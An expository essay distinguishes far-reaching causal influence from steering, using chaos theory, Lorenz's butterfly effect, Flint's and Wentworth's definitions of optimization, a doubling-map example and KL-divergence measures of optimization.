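# Far-reaching causal influence versus optimization at a distance

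## What it takes to count as steering something far away

Actors often influence distant outcomes without steering them. Someone who drops a lit match in a dry wood may start a fire that burns down a forest and lasts for weeks after the match has gone out. The fire would not have started without the match, but the person didn't choose which trees burned or where the fire stopped, and the same match dropped a day later, in a different wind, would have burned other trees. A thermostat set to 20 °C has a much smaller effect, changing the air in one room by a few degrees, but it does steer the temperature, because the room ends up close to 20 °C whether it started at 12 °C or 17 °C, and returns there after someone has left a window open.

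One variable has causal influence on another if changing the first would change the second, whether or not anyone can choose how. A match that starts a forest fire influences the forest in this sense, and so do the wind and the last rainfall. Steering is more demanding because it requires bringing a variable reliably into a region chosen in advance, despite disturbances. *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019), draws much the same line between causation and control, using remote control and ballistic trajectories as illustrations. A gunner causes a shell's flight but can't correct for a gust of wind after firing, whereas the pilot of a radio-controlled aircraft can correct for one during the flight.

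The chosen region need not be a single value. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, argues that biologists, engineers and theorists of causation tend to describe control as holding a variable constant, but that typical feedback mechanisms don't do this. A thermostat lets a room cool a little before turning the heating on and warm a little before turning it off, so it keeps the temperature within a band around 20 °C.

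### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Chaotic systems supply the best-known cases of far-reaching influence because almost every small change in them makes a large difference later, whereas most dropped matches go out without starting a fire. These systems follow deterministic rules, so the same exact state always leads to the same future. Popular accounts sometimes present chaos as a refutation of determinism, a mistake that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) traces to confusing determinism with predictability. Chaotic systems are hard to predict because nobody knows the starting state exactly, and two states too close for any instrument to tell apart will separate exponentially, with the gap multiplying by roughly the same factor in each equal stretch of time.

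Chaos requires motion that stays within bounds as well as exponential growth of small differences. If you multiply 0.5 by 1.1 repeatedly, small differences in the starting number grow exponentially, but the numbers climb forever without coming back near 0.5, and they are easy to predict. In a chaotic system, paths that have separated must fold back among one another because the motion is bounded, much as a baker stretches and folds dough until two neighbouring specks of flour end up in unrelated places.

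The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which small differences grow. Measured in bits per step, an exponent of one means that differences double at each step on average. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an error grows fourfold on the first step, grows threefold on the second, shrinks to a third on the next, then grows fourfold and finally twofold. Over the five steps it grows 32 times, equivalent to five doublings, so the average is one bit per step even though the error doubled on only one step and shrank on another. *Determining Lyapunov Exponents from a Time Series* (Wolf, Swift and colleagues, 1985) defines a system as chaotic if at least one of its exponents is positive. Mathematicians have not agreed on a definition of chaos, and every candidate has counterexamples, but most scientists have in mind a positive exponent together with bounded motion.

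From the exponent follows the prediction horizon, the time after which a given measurement error has grown so large that a detailed forecast is useless. Suppose a forecaster knows the state of a system to within one part in a million of its full range, and errors double every day. After ten days the error is about one part in a thousand. After twenty it has grown by a factor of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and is as large as the range itself. In general the horizon is

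T = (1/λ) log₂(Δ/δ₀),

where δ₀ is the error at the start, Δ is the largest error the forecaster will put up with, and λ is the exponent in bits per unit of time. The logarithm makes better instruments disappointing. Measuring a thousand times more finely would move the horizon in the example from twenty days to thirty. Moura and Grebogi (2011), in *Nonlinear Dynamics*, work through a more extreme case, in which the tolerable error is at first a thousand times the measurement error. A technological breakthrough then makes the measurement ten billion times more accurate, and the forecast reaches only about four times as far ahead.

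Anyone who disturbs a chaotic system changes its distant future. But to bring about a chosen outcome beyond the prediction horizon with a single disturbance, they would need to know the system's present state more exactly than any available measurement can show.

### Systems that move toward a target

If sensitivity makes influence hard to aim, steering looks like the opposite of sensitivity, because different starting points lead to the same end. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) uses this idea to define an optimizing system as one that moves predictably toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set of starting states (the basin), and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way.

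Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It repeatedly moves a guess x a small step downhill on the curve (x² − 2)², which falls to zero when x is the square root of two. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program carries on from the new number and still arrives at 1.41421356, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong answer. Flint counts every number the computer can store as a possible start, but some of them don't work. With Flint's step size, a guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, and a guess of 30 sends the program toward ever larger numbers. This error doesn't affect the definition, because Flint insists elsewhere that every basin, the set of starts that lead to the target, is limited. For example, a crew of builders sealed in a chamber with materials and a blueprint will rebuild a wall that somebody knocks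 down overnight, but they will not recover from losing all their materials.

Steering requires something that brings the system back after a disturbance. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because if you move one of them a few inches, they come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite does not qualify either, since after a push it settles into a new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one. Chaos plays no part in the satellite's case, so removing chaos from a system does not turn influence into steering.

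A reviewer of the essay objects that this is nearly the textbook notion of an attractor, the set of states on which a system's paths converge. The reviewer also considers the clause about disturbances redundant, since the tendency survives any disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin. This is logically correct, but when part of the system is an actor with a plan, it is easy to overlook how much the basin has to contain. A plan may succeed from a hundred different starting points but have no provision for anything that goes wrong on the third day, in which case the states where something has gone wrong that day are outside the basin. Asking about disturbances separately reveals such gaps.

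Flint deliberately left a larger gap between the definition and steering. The definition applies to whole systems and does not specify which part produces the result. A tree qualifies because it grows toward its full size even after someone saws off a branch. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley also qualifies, weakly, although nobody is steering it.

### Distance, and the rock that optimizes itself

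John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, approached the problem from the actor's side in 2022. If we draw a boundary around a rock and call everything that crosses it outward an action, we can describe the rock as a perfect optimizer whose goal is to do exactly what it does. No observation could refute this description, and it is useless. Wentworth therefore counts only the optimization of things far away from the actor, which he calls optimization at a distance. In his sense, two parts of the world are far apart when many layers of intermediate causes lie between them. Someone planning a party acts today to affect an evening weeks ahead, and the layers are the successive states of the world in between. The rock has no such distant effect, and a room it is placed in stays much as it was.

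Distance in this sense is the number of causal steps, which has little to do with physical distance. A radio command can reach a spacecraft millions of kilometres away in a few steps, while a rumour may pass through forty people before it reaches the other side of an office building.

One might reply that distance changes nothing, because any goal for a distant outcome X translates into a score for the actor's own actions A:

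u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)].

The score of an action is the value that the actor can expect from the distant outcome after taking it. Wentworth accepts the translation and points out that it need not work in reverse. Whoever optimizes something remote is also optimizing their own actions, in a sense, but a score for actions need not correspond to any goal for something remote, and the rock's does not. He did not offer a proof, with the proposal, that some systems optimize at a distance and others fail to. He did offer a picture, the phased array: many small antennas, each too weak to matter, timed so that their signals add up to one wave that carries a long way. (He also expects distant things to affect each other only through a fairly small summary of what survives the steps between them.)

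The forest fire is also many causal layers away from the match, so distance cannot be the only difference. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth describes a system that steers remote parts of the world into "a relatively-small chunk of their state space" (the set of all states they could be in). This combines his idea of distance with Flint's small target set.

### Four tests

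The four questions below are meant to distinguish steering from influence. They draw on both writers' conditions and the debate around them, but no single author proposes them as a set. They apply to outcomes that are already distant in Wentworth's sense.

1. Was a small target region fixed in advance? Billiard balls always stop somewhere, and a person who draws the target after they have stopped can credit any shot with perfect aim.

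2. Does the system reach the region from many starting states, and in spite of disturbances? Flint treats this as a matter of degree and asks in how many respects one can disturb the system, and how badly, before it misses. A self-driving car copes with being a few metres out of place and does not cope with altered memory chips. Thane Ruthenis, in a comment on Wentworth's essay, sets the bar very high, with a thermostat that keeps a room warm while a hostile civilization tries to cool it. Wentworth replied that he had meant to require robustness from the start and had forgotten to notice its absence.

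3. Would a different target have led to different actions that also succeed? This adapts what Flint calls retargetability. Change a few memory cells in a robot that carries a vase to the table, and it will carry the vase to the shelf. No comparably tiny change will make a ball roll to some other part of its valley. A tree is in between, because growing leaves of another shape would take the same genetic edit in all its cells at once.

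4. Would the outcome have been likely without the actor? The thought comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who identifies optimization by its results: the world ends up in a state that ranks high in an agent's preferences and had little chance of arising spontaneously. Yudkowsky expresses the improbability as a number of bits.

Flint explicitly prefers the second test to the fourth as the mark of optimization, and the choice sometimes matters. A robot placed in the valley to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust than the ball alone, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. But if no barrier appears, the ball would have reached the bottom anyway, and the robot has achieved nothing. An account of what an actor has done therefore needs the fourth test as well as the second. A thermostat passes all four tests on a cold night but fails the fourth on a mild evening when the room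 would have stayed at 20 °C by itself.

The reviewer who compared Flint's definition to an attractor holds that an agent must also learn, meaning that it can steer in a range of possible worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in, something a thermostat cannot do. The reviewer's practical concern is that without this condition, a pandemic and a runaway climate would count as the same kind of danger as a scheming machine. The condition is reasonable for agency, but steering is a broader notion, because an actor can steer one outcome in one world without being able to do so in any other.

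A nuclear bomb, an example Flint raised in the comments on Wentworth's essay, best shows why reliability is not enough. It dependably changes a great many distant objects, regardless of the weather or how people have arranged the furniture. It therefore does well on the second test, and also on the fourth, because cities do not usually collapse by themselves. But the objects end up as rubble and gas in a high-entropy state, and Flint doubted that this was a small part of the state space. Eigil Rischel replied that "high entropy" more or less means a large part of the state space. Adam Jermyn argued instead that the bomb falls short because it succeeds by brute force and does the same thing in any surroundings, whereas steering should involve actions that fit the situation. His criterion is close to the third test.

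### Small by what measure?

Rischel's answer depends on how one measures the state space, as the thermostat shows. Air in a sealed room has more possible molecular arrangements at 20 °C than at 5 °C. By a count of arrangements, a thermostat that warms a cold room moves it into a larger part of its state space, just as the bomb does to a city, and should fail the first test. It passes only because people measure the room by its temperature, and one degree either side of 20 °C is a narrow band on that scale. A change of scale can also let the bomb pass. If the only possibilities are "standing" and "flattened", then "flattened" is one outcome out of two, and a general who named the city beforehand has steered it there. A commenter called Shmi proposed a black hole as something that draws distant matter into a small set of states. A black hole occupies a small volume of space, but physicists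 assign it enormous entropy.

This is a serious objection to the first test and to Flint's definition, because both depend on the word "small". Even an ordinary system can be made to count as a powerful optimizer by changing only its description. If the description includes enough dummy variables that reset to zero at every step, the set of starting states becomes as large as one likes, while the set of final states doesn't grow. The reviewer of Flint's essay raises the related worry that a target set sorts outcomes into hits and misses, although most goals can be met to different degrees.

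The most workable fix is to measure the target's size by probability, and to call the target small if the outcome was unlikely to land there without the actor. Dummy variables then make no difference, because they would have gone to zero anyway. But the first test now depends on the same comparison as the fourth, and mainly adds the requirement that someone fixed the target beforehand. The comparison also has to be specified, since "without the actor" can mean several things. If the alternative to the thermostat is no heating, the room might be at 8 °C by morning. With the heating stuck on full, it might reach 27 °C. A result of 20 °C is unlikely under either alternative, so it can be attributed to the thermostat. But if the alternative is a tenant who gets up and turns the radiator by hand, the room would have been at about 20 °C anyway.

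## A butterfly's wingbeat and a distant tornado

The butterfly effect goes back to Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who around 1960 was simulating an imaginary atmosphere of twelve variables on a desk-sized computer. Lorenz (1993), in *The Essence of Chaos*, recalled that he once wanted to examine part of a run more closely, so he stopped the computer, typed in a line of numbers it had printed earlier, and restarted it. An hour later the computer had simulated about two months of weather, and the new figures looked nothing like the old ones. The cause was rounding. The computer worked to six decimal places but printed only three, so the second run started from slightly different values, and the differences doubled about every four days.

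The formula for the prediction horizon gives a similar answer. Rounding to three places causes an error of at most 0.0005, which takes eleven doublings, or 44 days, to grow to about 1. Lorenz found that the two runs lost all resemblance sometime in the second month.

Popular versions of the story mention a single number. *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon* (Campbell, 2025) gives it as 0.506127, cut to 0.506, while the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine gave 0.785329 in 1990. Lorenz retyped twelve numbers, so both may be right. The usual date for the episode is 1961, which also appears in *Edward Norton Lorenz* (Emanuel, 2011), a fellow meteorologist's memoir of him. That date is harder to accept, because Lorenz remembered describing the episode at a meeting in Tokyo in 1960.

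Lorenz then looked for a simpler system that behaved in the same way. He found it in a model of a fluid layer heated from below, which his colleague Barry Saltzman had built with seven variables. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, kept three of them:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = rx − y − xz

dz/dt = xy − bz

Here x measures how vigorously the fluid turns over, y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and z measures how far the temperature departs from an even gradient between bottom and top. The constants σ, r and b reflect the type of fluid, the strength of the heating and the shape of the circulating cells. Lorenz set them to 10, 28 and 8/3. With these values the fluid circulates in one direction with growing oscillations, then reverses and does the same in the other direction. The number of oscillations before each reversal varies irregularly.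 A three-dimensional plot of x, y and z over time has two lobes and happens to look like a butterfly.

### Errors that spread from small scales to large

The three equations of Lorenz's 1963 model cannot show whether a real butterfly matters, because they do not describe how small movements of air affect large ones. In that model, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as desired by measuring the initial state precisely enough. Lorenz studied the interaction between scales in 1969 and proposed that some fluids with many scales of motion can be predicted only a finite time ahead, however small the initial error.

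The climate physicist Tim Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the reasoning with some simple arithmetic. Suppose a weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and can forecast low-pressure systems seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes removes some error, but the remaining error now sits in smaller eddies, where it doubles twice as fast. The improvement therefore adds three and a half days instead of seven. Halving the boxes again adds one and three-quarter days, and so on:

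7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

If Lorenz was right, nobody could aim at a particular storm more than about two weeks ahead, no matter how much they spent on instruments. His theory is more widely accepted than the model behind it. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to the model is that Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasized results for a pattern of energy typical of three-dimensional turbulence. Nobody has proved that the full equations of fluid flow imply a limit on prediction that better instruments couldn't overcome. Palmer linked this question to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns whether those equations have smooth, unique solutions.

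The butterfly example dates from a talk Lorenz gave in Washington in 1972. He had earlier used a sea gull. Philip Merilees, who organized the session, chose the famous title about Brazil and Texas without being able to check with him. The talk, *Predictability* (Lorenz, 1972), began with two propositions. If one flap can help to generate a tornado, so can every other flap of that butterfly and of millions of other butterflies. And if a flap can help to generate a tornado, "it can equally well be instrumental in preventing a tornado". Lorenz suggested that, over the years, tiny disturbances don't change how often tornadoes occur, and at most change the order in which weather events occur.

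The talk does not answer the question in its title. Lorenz thought the evidence that the atmosphere is unstable was overwhelming. Errors in large weather patterns double in about three days, and errors in the position of single clouds double within hours. He believed, with less confidence, that the small errors disturb the large patterns after a day or so. But a butterfly moves a small volume of air, and its influence might spread in turbulent air but not in calm air. Brazil and Texas also lie mostly in opposite hemispheres, and Lorenz considered it possible that an error could travel thousands of miles without crossing the equator.

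### Growth or damping

Meteorologists still disagree about whether a butterfly's wingbeat can cause a distant tornado. In Physics Today's *Butterfly effects* (2024), Roger Pielke, Bo-Wen Shen and Xubin Zeng concluded that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because at such a small scale friction between molecules dominates and turns the air's motion into heat. Palmer (2024), also in *Butterfly effects*, replied that this was plausible but not rigorous, since nobody had proved or disproved the effect. He pointed to theoretical work suggesting that even the motions of single molecules may alter large flows within a finite time.

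Global weather models are too coarse to settle the matter. In 2024, the best had boxes about 10 km wide and treated the air inside each box as uniform. *Growth of small localized perturbations in Surface Quasi-Geostrophic turbulence* (2026) describes finer simulations of a simplified rotating fluid, and its results partly support each side. A small disturbance inside a vortex lost much of its energy, then began to grow exponentially. Damping can therefore delay a disturbance without erasing it, at least in this model. In real air, molecules also collide at random, and *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) argues that this noise becomes significant for very small disturbances. Once friction has weakened a wingbeat to that level, it is one of countless similar disturbances.

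Larger errors may also outweigh the effect of a butterfly's wingbeat. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that, in forecasts of two winter storms, the initial uncertainty was greatest in the longest waves. They suggest that such forecasts often fail because of errors in large features, not only because errors spread upward from the smallest scales.

Whether the wingbeat steers anything does not depend on who is right in this dispute. If Pielke and his colleagues are right, the butterfly has no influence on Texas. Influence is harder to separate from steering if Palmer is right and the disturbance grows.

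### Different futures, same spread

Meteorologists can compare the same month of weather with and without the butterfly only in a computer simulation. Since they never know the present weather exactly, they start many forecasts from slightly different states, all compatible with the measurements, and call the set an ensemble. Lorenz suggested this method in the 1960s, and forecasters now typically run about 50 forecasts at a time. If the forecasts stay close together, the weather is in a predictable state. Lorenz (2005), in *A look at some details of the growth of initial uncertainties*, measures the uncertainty as the root-mean-square distance of the forecasts from their mean.

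Suppose a forecaster runs 1,000 forecasts far beyond the prediction horizon, and 30 of them have a tornado in a certain Texas county on a certain day. The forecaster then repeats every run with the same wingbeat added at the start. If the disturbance has had time to grow to full size, each new run is practically unrelated to the original. About 29 of the 30 tornadoes disappear, and about 29 others appear in runs that had none. The wingbeat has changed the outcome in about 58 runs, but the chance of a tornado is still about 3 percent.

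The real atmosphere takes only one course, and whether a tornado formed may well have depended on the wingbeat. But someone who wanted to cause a tornado by releasing a butterfly would have to know which of the thousand runs matches the real atmosphere, and no available measurement can show that. In Lorenz's pinball machine, a small difference between the paths of two balls can easily grow tenfold at each pin, so a player needs ten times finer control to choose one more pin along the way. A slight push becomes harder to aim at the same rate as its effect grows, because both result from the same sensitivity.

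The philosopher Charlotte Werndl (2009), in *What are the new implications of chaos for unpredictability?*, expresses this in terms of probability. She defines chaos by a property called mixing, which means that any bundle of starting states eventually spreads through all the regions that the system visits, in the same proportions as any other bundle. For an early event B and a later event A,

P(A | B) → P(A)

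as the time between them grows. Learning that B happened ends up making A neither more nor less likely. This holds when B covers a range of states, however narrow, but not when B is a single exact state.

### What survives chaos

John D. Cook, who writes about applied mathematics, draws a practical conclusion from the same behaviour and calls it "the other butterfly effect". He holds that a wingbeat usually has no effect, even in a chaotic system, and that a raging bull may have little more effect than a wingbeat in the long run. If the claim is about a single history, it conflicts with Lorenz's simulation, in which a rounding error changed everything after a few weeks. It is much more convincing if it is about frequencies. If a bull replaces the butterfly in the thousand forecasts, the tornadoes occur in a different set of runs, but there are still about 30 of them. Chaos therefore gives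 some protection against unskilled tampering, since a saboteur who disturbs the air at random can't make tornadoes more common.

Cook adds that changing a system's structure may achieve more than adjusting its inputs. In Lorenz's three equations, this would mean changing the constants. If r falls from 28 to 20, below the threshold of 24.74, steady circulation becomes stable, so a fluid that starts close to it settles into it.

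Wentworth has used billiard balls to argue that chaos erases detail and preserves only a few quantities. On a frictionless table, each collision magnifies any uncertainty about the balls' positions and directions, until the early measurements no longer help predict where any ball is. The collisions don't change the total energy, so it stays predictable. A player who shifts the cue slightly changes all the later positions but can't choose what they will be. The player can choose how much energy the balls will have an hour later, since hitting the cue ball twice as fast gives them four times as much.

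The atmosphere retains even less of its initial state than the billiard table does. Lorenz included heating and friction in his equations because a system that conserves energy always ends with the amount it started with. Friction eventually dissipates the energy that a wingbeat adds to the air.

### A system that converges by itself

Heating and friction also lead to an awkward case for Flint's definition, which requires a system to move predictably from a large basin to a small target set and to keep doing so after disturbances. The Lorenz model does exactly this. Imagine a small cloud of starting states, each of them a point with coordinates x, y and z. As the equations carry the points along, the volume V of the cloud changes at the rate

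(1/V) dV/dt = −(σ + 1 + b) = −13⅔.

In the time a typical loop around one wing takes, the cloud shrinks to 0.00007 of its volume. All paths eventually close in on the attractor, a set with no volume. Lorenz found that paths starting well outside the attractor soon reached it. A path that a disturbance has knocked off the attractor also returns to it.

Yet beyond the horizon nobody can predict which wing the system will be on. Paths can diverge strongly even while volumes shrink, which Emanuel notes scientists had assumed was impossible. A cloud of points can lose volume and grow longer at the same time. The equations flatten it into a thin sheet, then stretch the sheet and fold it over, so two points in the sheet can move apart while both approach the attractor. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* explains that the weather's attractor is the climate, meaning all the weather patterns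 that have some chance of occurring. We can be confident that next January's weather in Texas will be of a kind that Texas has, without knowing what it will be.

The butterfly does not contribute to this convergence. Its wingbeat changes x, y and z, but the rate of −13⅔ depends only on the constants σ and b. The wingbeat moves the system from one path to another, and both paths lead to the same attractor equally fast.

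Flint could accept the Lorenz model as an optimizing system, as he accepts the ball in the valley. But the case is a good reason to measure a target's size by probability rather than volume. The attractor has zero volume, yet it is as large as a target can be when measured by probability, because the system was practically certain to end up there anyway.

### The four tests

A butterfly has no target in Texas, so it fails the first test. A person who releases one hoping for a tornado in a particular county on a particular day passes, because the test requires only a small target fixed in advance, and wishing for an outcome is enough to have one.

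Even if a butterfly's wingbeat leads to a distant tornado, its influence is not robust. A second butterfly nearby could prevent the tornado, and the same wingbeat in a slightly different atmosphere would probably have led to a calm day.

The person who released the butterfly also fails the third test, on switching targets, because they had no way to find out which other wingbeat, if any, might have kept the county calm. Small nudges can keep Lorenz's three-variable model on one wing of its attractor, but only when someone calculates them from forecasts of the model's path.

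The fourth test has to compare the outcome's probability with and without the actor. The butterfly fails it because the chance of a tornado is 3 percent either way. The tornado's low probability without the butterfly is not enough to pass the test, since by that reasoning a gambler who blows on the dice before a double six has steered them.

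## A doubling rule in which the same nudge can be blind or aimed

Nobody can measure the atmosphere finely enough to aim a wingbeat, so the weather cannot show what a better-informed actor would achieve with an equally small push. A much simpler chaotic system can. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole part if there is one:

xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ mod 1.

Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.6, then 0.2 (because 1.2 loses its 1), 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 again. Dropping the whole part keeps the number between 0 and 1. The sequence eventually repeats if it starts from a fraction such as 0.3, but for almost all starting numbers between 0 and 1 it never does. Small differences double at every step, so the Lyapunov exponent is exactly one bit per step.

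The rule is easiest to follow in binary, where doubling moves every digit one place to the left, as multiplying by ten does in decimal. Dropping the whole part then deletes the digit that crossed the point, so 0.1011… becomes 0.011…. After 30 steps, the first 30 digits are gone and the original 31st digit is now first.

Suppose that all starting numbers are equally likely, and that an actor may add a nudge of (j/16) × 2⁻³⁰ at the start, where j is a whole number from 0 to 15. The largest nudge is about 0.87 billionths. Thirty doublings multiply the nudge by 2³⁰, so the final number shifts by exactly j/16, wrapping round to 0 if it passes 1. With j = 8, a nudge of less than half a billionth moves the result halfway across the range.

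Suppose an actor wants the result to lie between 3/16 and 4/16 but picks j without looking at the starting number. The actor has a great deal of influence, because changing j changes the result from every start, by an amount the actor can calculate in advance. But the result lands in the target only one time in sixteen, whichever j the actor picks, because shifting a number that is equally likely to be anywhere leaves it equally likely to be anywhere. The actor knows how large the effect of a change will be, which the person with the butterfly does not, but is no more likely to hit the target.

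Now suppose the actor reads digits 31 to 34 of the starting number before choosing. Read as a binary number k from 0 to 15, these four digits give the sixteenth of the range where the result would fall without a nudge. If they are 1011, k is 11, and the result would lie between 11/16 and 12/16. The actor picks j = 8, because 11 + 8 = 19, which wraps round to 3. For every k and every target, some j works, so the actor can put the result in any chosen sixteenth every time, using the same sixteen nudges as before.

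The first 30 digits are no help. An actor who knew all of them and nothing more would know the starting number to within a billionth, and would still hit the target one time in sixteen. Adding the 31st digit raises the chance to one in eight, and each of the next three doubles it again. (A general theorem of control theory limits how much any measurement can buy.)

### What aiming costs

The 34th binary digit is worth 2⁻³⁴, or about six parts in a hundred billion. The same precision along the equator would be about two millimetres. An ordinary instrument finds the large digits of a quantity before the small ones, so it has to establish all 34 to reach the useful four. Some instruments can find the small digits without the large ones. An interferometer, for example, can measure a mirror's position as a fraction of a wavelength of light without showing how many whole wavelengths away it is.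 A device of that kind would need to supply only four digits, but it would still have to be extremely accurate, because an error of 2⁻³⁸ shifts the result by 1/256, enough to miss the target one time in sixteen.

A small unmeasured disturbance can also spoil the aim. Suppose something moves the starting number by a random amount of up to a millionth after the actor has taken the reading. Thirty doublings enlarge this shift to as much as 1,074 times the whole range. The result wraps round so often that the chance of hitting the target returns to about one in sixteen. The actor could have compensated for a disturbance of known size, but not for this unmeasured one, which can be over a thousand times larger than the largest nudge.

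The same disturbance at step 20 would have only ten doublings left, so it would grow to about 0.001 at most and cause a miss less than 2 percent of the time. An actor who waits until step 20 to look and push can use a much less precise instrument, one that resolves about one part in 16,000. But the push then has to be about a million times as large, because it has twenty fewer doublings to grow.

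The blind actor passes only the first of the four tests of steering, because it has a target. The aimed actor clearly passes the third, since a different target calls for a different nudge that works equally well, and the fourth, since the chance of success rises from one in sixteen to certainty. It passes the second only in part. It succeeds from any starting number, but a tiny disturbance after the reading is enough to make it fail.

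### Counting optimization in bits

Wentworth measures how much an actor has optimized something by comparing two probability distributions. His example is a marble in a box with 16 slots, each equally likely to hold it. Someone turns the box on its side, shakes it and sets it down, so the marble ends up in one of the four slots on the lower side. Going from 16 possible slots to four halves the number twice, which makes two bits of optimization.

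The general formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/Q(x)].

Here P(x) is the actual probability of outcome x, and Q(x) is the probability it would have without the actor's optimization, given by the reference distribution. Each of the four lower slots has a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/16, so the ratio P(x)/Q(x) is 4 and its base-2 logarithm is 2. Under the doubling rule, the aimed actor raises the probability of one sixteenth of the range from 1/16 to 1, which is four bits of optimization. The blind actor leaves every ratio at 1, which is zero bits.

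An actor who always hits a target covering one sixteenth of the possible outcomes performs four bits of optimization. One who hits it only half the time, and otherwise lands at random among the other outcomes, performs about one bit, not the two one might expect.

### Why amplification adds no steering

Wentworth proved that these bits can't increase with distance. Let M₀ be the actor's outputs, M₁ the first layer of things they affect, M₂ the next layer, and so on. The actual world and the reference world may differ in what the actor does, but the rest of the world must respond the same way in both, so the probabilities of Mᵢ₊₁ given Mᵢ are the same with and without optimization. Under this condition, the divergence at layer i + 1 is never larger than at layer i.

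The proof takes two lines. Write D(M) for the divergence between the actual and reference distributions of M, and D(M | N) for the average divergence that remains in M once N is known. The divergence of two neighbouring layers taken together can be split in either order:

D(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁) = D(Mᵢ) + D(Mᵢ₊₁ | Mᵢ)

D(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁) = D(Mᵢ₊₁) + D(Mᵢ | Mᵢ₊₁)

The last term of the first line is zero because the world responds in the same way in both cases. The last term of the second line is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. Therefore D(Mᵢ) equals D(Mᵢ₊₁) plus a nonnegative term.

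The bits can disappear quickly. Suppose that after the box is set down, there is a 1/2 chance that a child takes the marble out and drops it into a slot at random. Each lower slot then has a probability of 5/32 and each of the others 1/32, so the two bits fall to about 0.45.

If an actor could set the starting number of the doubling rule to 34 binary digits, that would be 34 bits of optimization. The rule deletes one digit per step, so only four bits are left after 30 steps. Each step also doubles the remaining differences, but this amplification can't restore the lost bits. In this rule, the Lyapunov exponent is therefore also the rate at which the actor's choice of starting point stops mattering.

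This kind of amplification can be used to send messages. Hayes, Grebogi and Ott (1993), in *Information Transmission Using Chaos*, simulated an electrical oscillator whose voltage has positive and negative peaks in an irregular order, and treated the peaks as ones and zeros. They first let it run freely and recorded which digits followed each state. To send a message, they nudged the oscillator once per cycle to a nearby state whose next N digits were the same except for the last, which they set to the next digit of the message. That digit appeared in the signal N cycles later. They sent the word "chaos" this way, with corrections that were very small compared with the signal. They had to add extra digits to the message because the circuit never produces a single peak of one sign between two of the other.

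The message entered and left at one digit per cycle. The chaotic circuit contributed the power, so low-power electronics could control a large output signal. *Using Chaos for Digital Communications* reports that the method also works in real oscillators, with extremely small pulses of current.

### Where the four bits come from

The aimed nudge seems at first to contradict the theorem. Its size depends on digits 31 to 34, whose sixteen possible values are equally likely, so over many runs the aimed actor uses each j equally often, as does a blind actor who picks j at random. Someone who saw only a list of the nudges could not tell the two actors apart, and the divergence between them is zero, yet thirty steps later it is four bits.

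The theorem applies only if the first layer includes the starting number as well as the nudge, because the same nudge has different consequences in the two cases. If a blind actor happens to pick j = 8, the result can fall anywhere, whereas the aimed actor picks 8 only when it will put the result in the target. The blind actor produces all 256 combinations of j and k equally often. The aimed actor produces only 16 of them, one for each k, so each has a probability of 1/16 instead of 1/256. The ratio is 16, so the divergence is already four bits at the first layer.

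With a random nudge as the reference, the bits at each stage are as follows.

| What is measured | Random nudge | Aimed nudge |
|---|---|---|
| The nudge alone | 0 | 0 |
| The nudge and the starting number together | 0 | 4 |
| The number after 30 steps | 0 | 4 |
| The number after 32 steps | 0 | 2 |
| The number after 34 steps | 0 | 0 |

The actor has finished steering once the nudge is in place. Digits 31 to 34 now specify the target, but their effect on the number is too small for most instruments to detect. The next thirty steps bring them to the front. Four steps later the rule has deleted them too, and the number is again equally likely to be anywhere.

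Mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another, makes this possible. Daniel C describes in *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* how an actor that already shares information with a system can make the system more orderly without creating disorder elsewhere. Under the doubling rule, the first 34 digits of the starting number contain 34 bits of uncertainty before the nudge, and the actor's record of the last four of them adds nothing because it is a copy. The nudge overwrites those four digits with the target. The number then has 30 bits of uncertainty and the actor's record, which is no longer a copy, has four, so the total is still 34.

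### What would have happened otherwise

Readers of Wentworth's proof objected most to its unspecified reference distribution. One of them imagined an online game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs per second. In an hour a player makes 36 million such choices, so even a perfect player can bring about only events that already had a probability of at least 2⁻³⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Another reader answered that this assumes the keys would otherwise be pressed at random, whereas a game without a player receives no key presses. If the reference distribution gives every key press a probability of zero, a single press makes the divergence infinite and the theorem rules nothing out. Someone replied that the choice of reference distribution was outside the scope of Wentworth's work, and resembled the question of where the probabilities in statistical mechanics come from.

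That is a fair way to limit a theorem, but anyone who applies it still has to choose an alternative to compare with the aimed nudge. In the doubling rule, how much this choice matters depends on where one measures. If the alternative is no nudge, so that j is always 0, the divergence of the nudges is infinite. The divergence of the final number is still four bits, because that number is equally likely to be anywhere whether the actor adds a random nudge or none. It is therefore safer to measure what the actor has changed than to measure the actor's behaviour.

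Even then, the count depends on what the person counting knows. Someone who knew the starting number exactly would also know where the result would fall without a nudge. For that observer, an actor who moves the result elsewhere performs infinitely many bits of optimization, and an actor who finds it already heading for the target performs none. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an essay that compares several ways of counting, complained that on such a definition nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything. The reply was that the measure is based on how surprising the outcome would be to a person who believed no optimizer was at work. Another commenter, still unconvinced, pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and said that working out how likely it is by default is nearly the whole problem.

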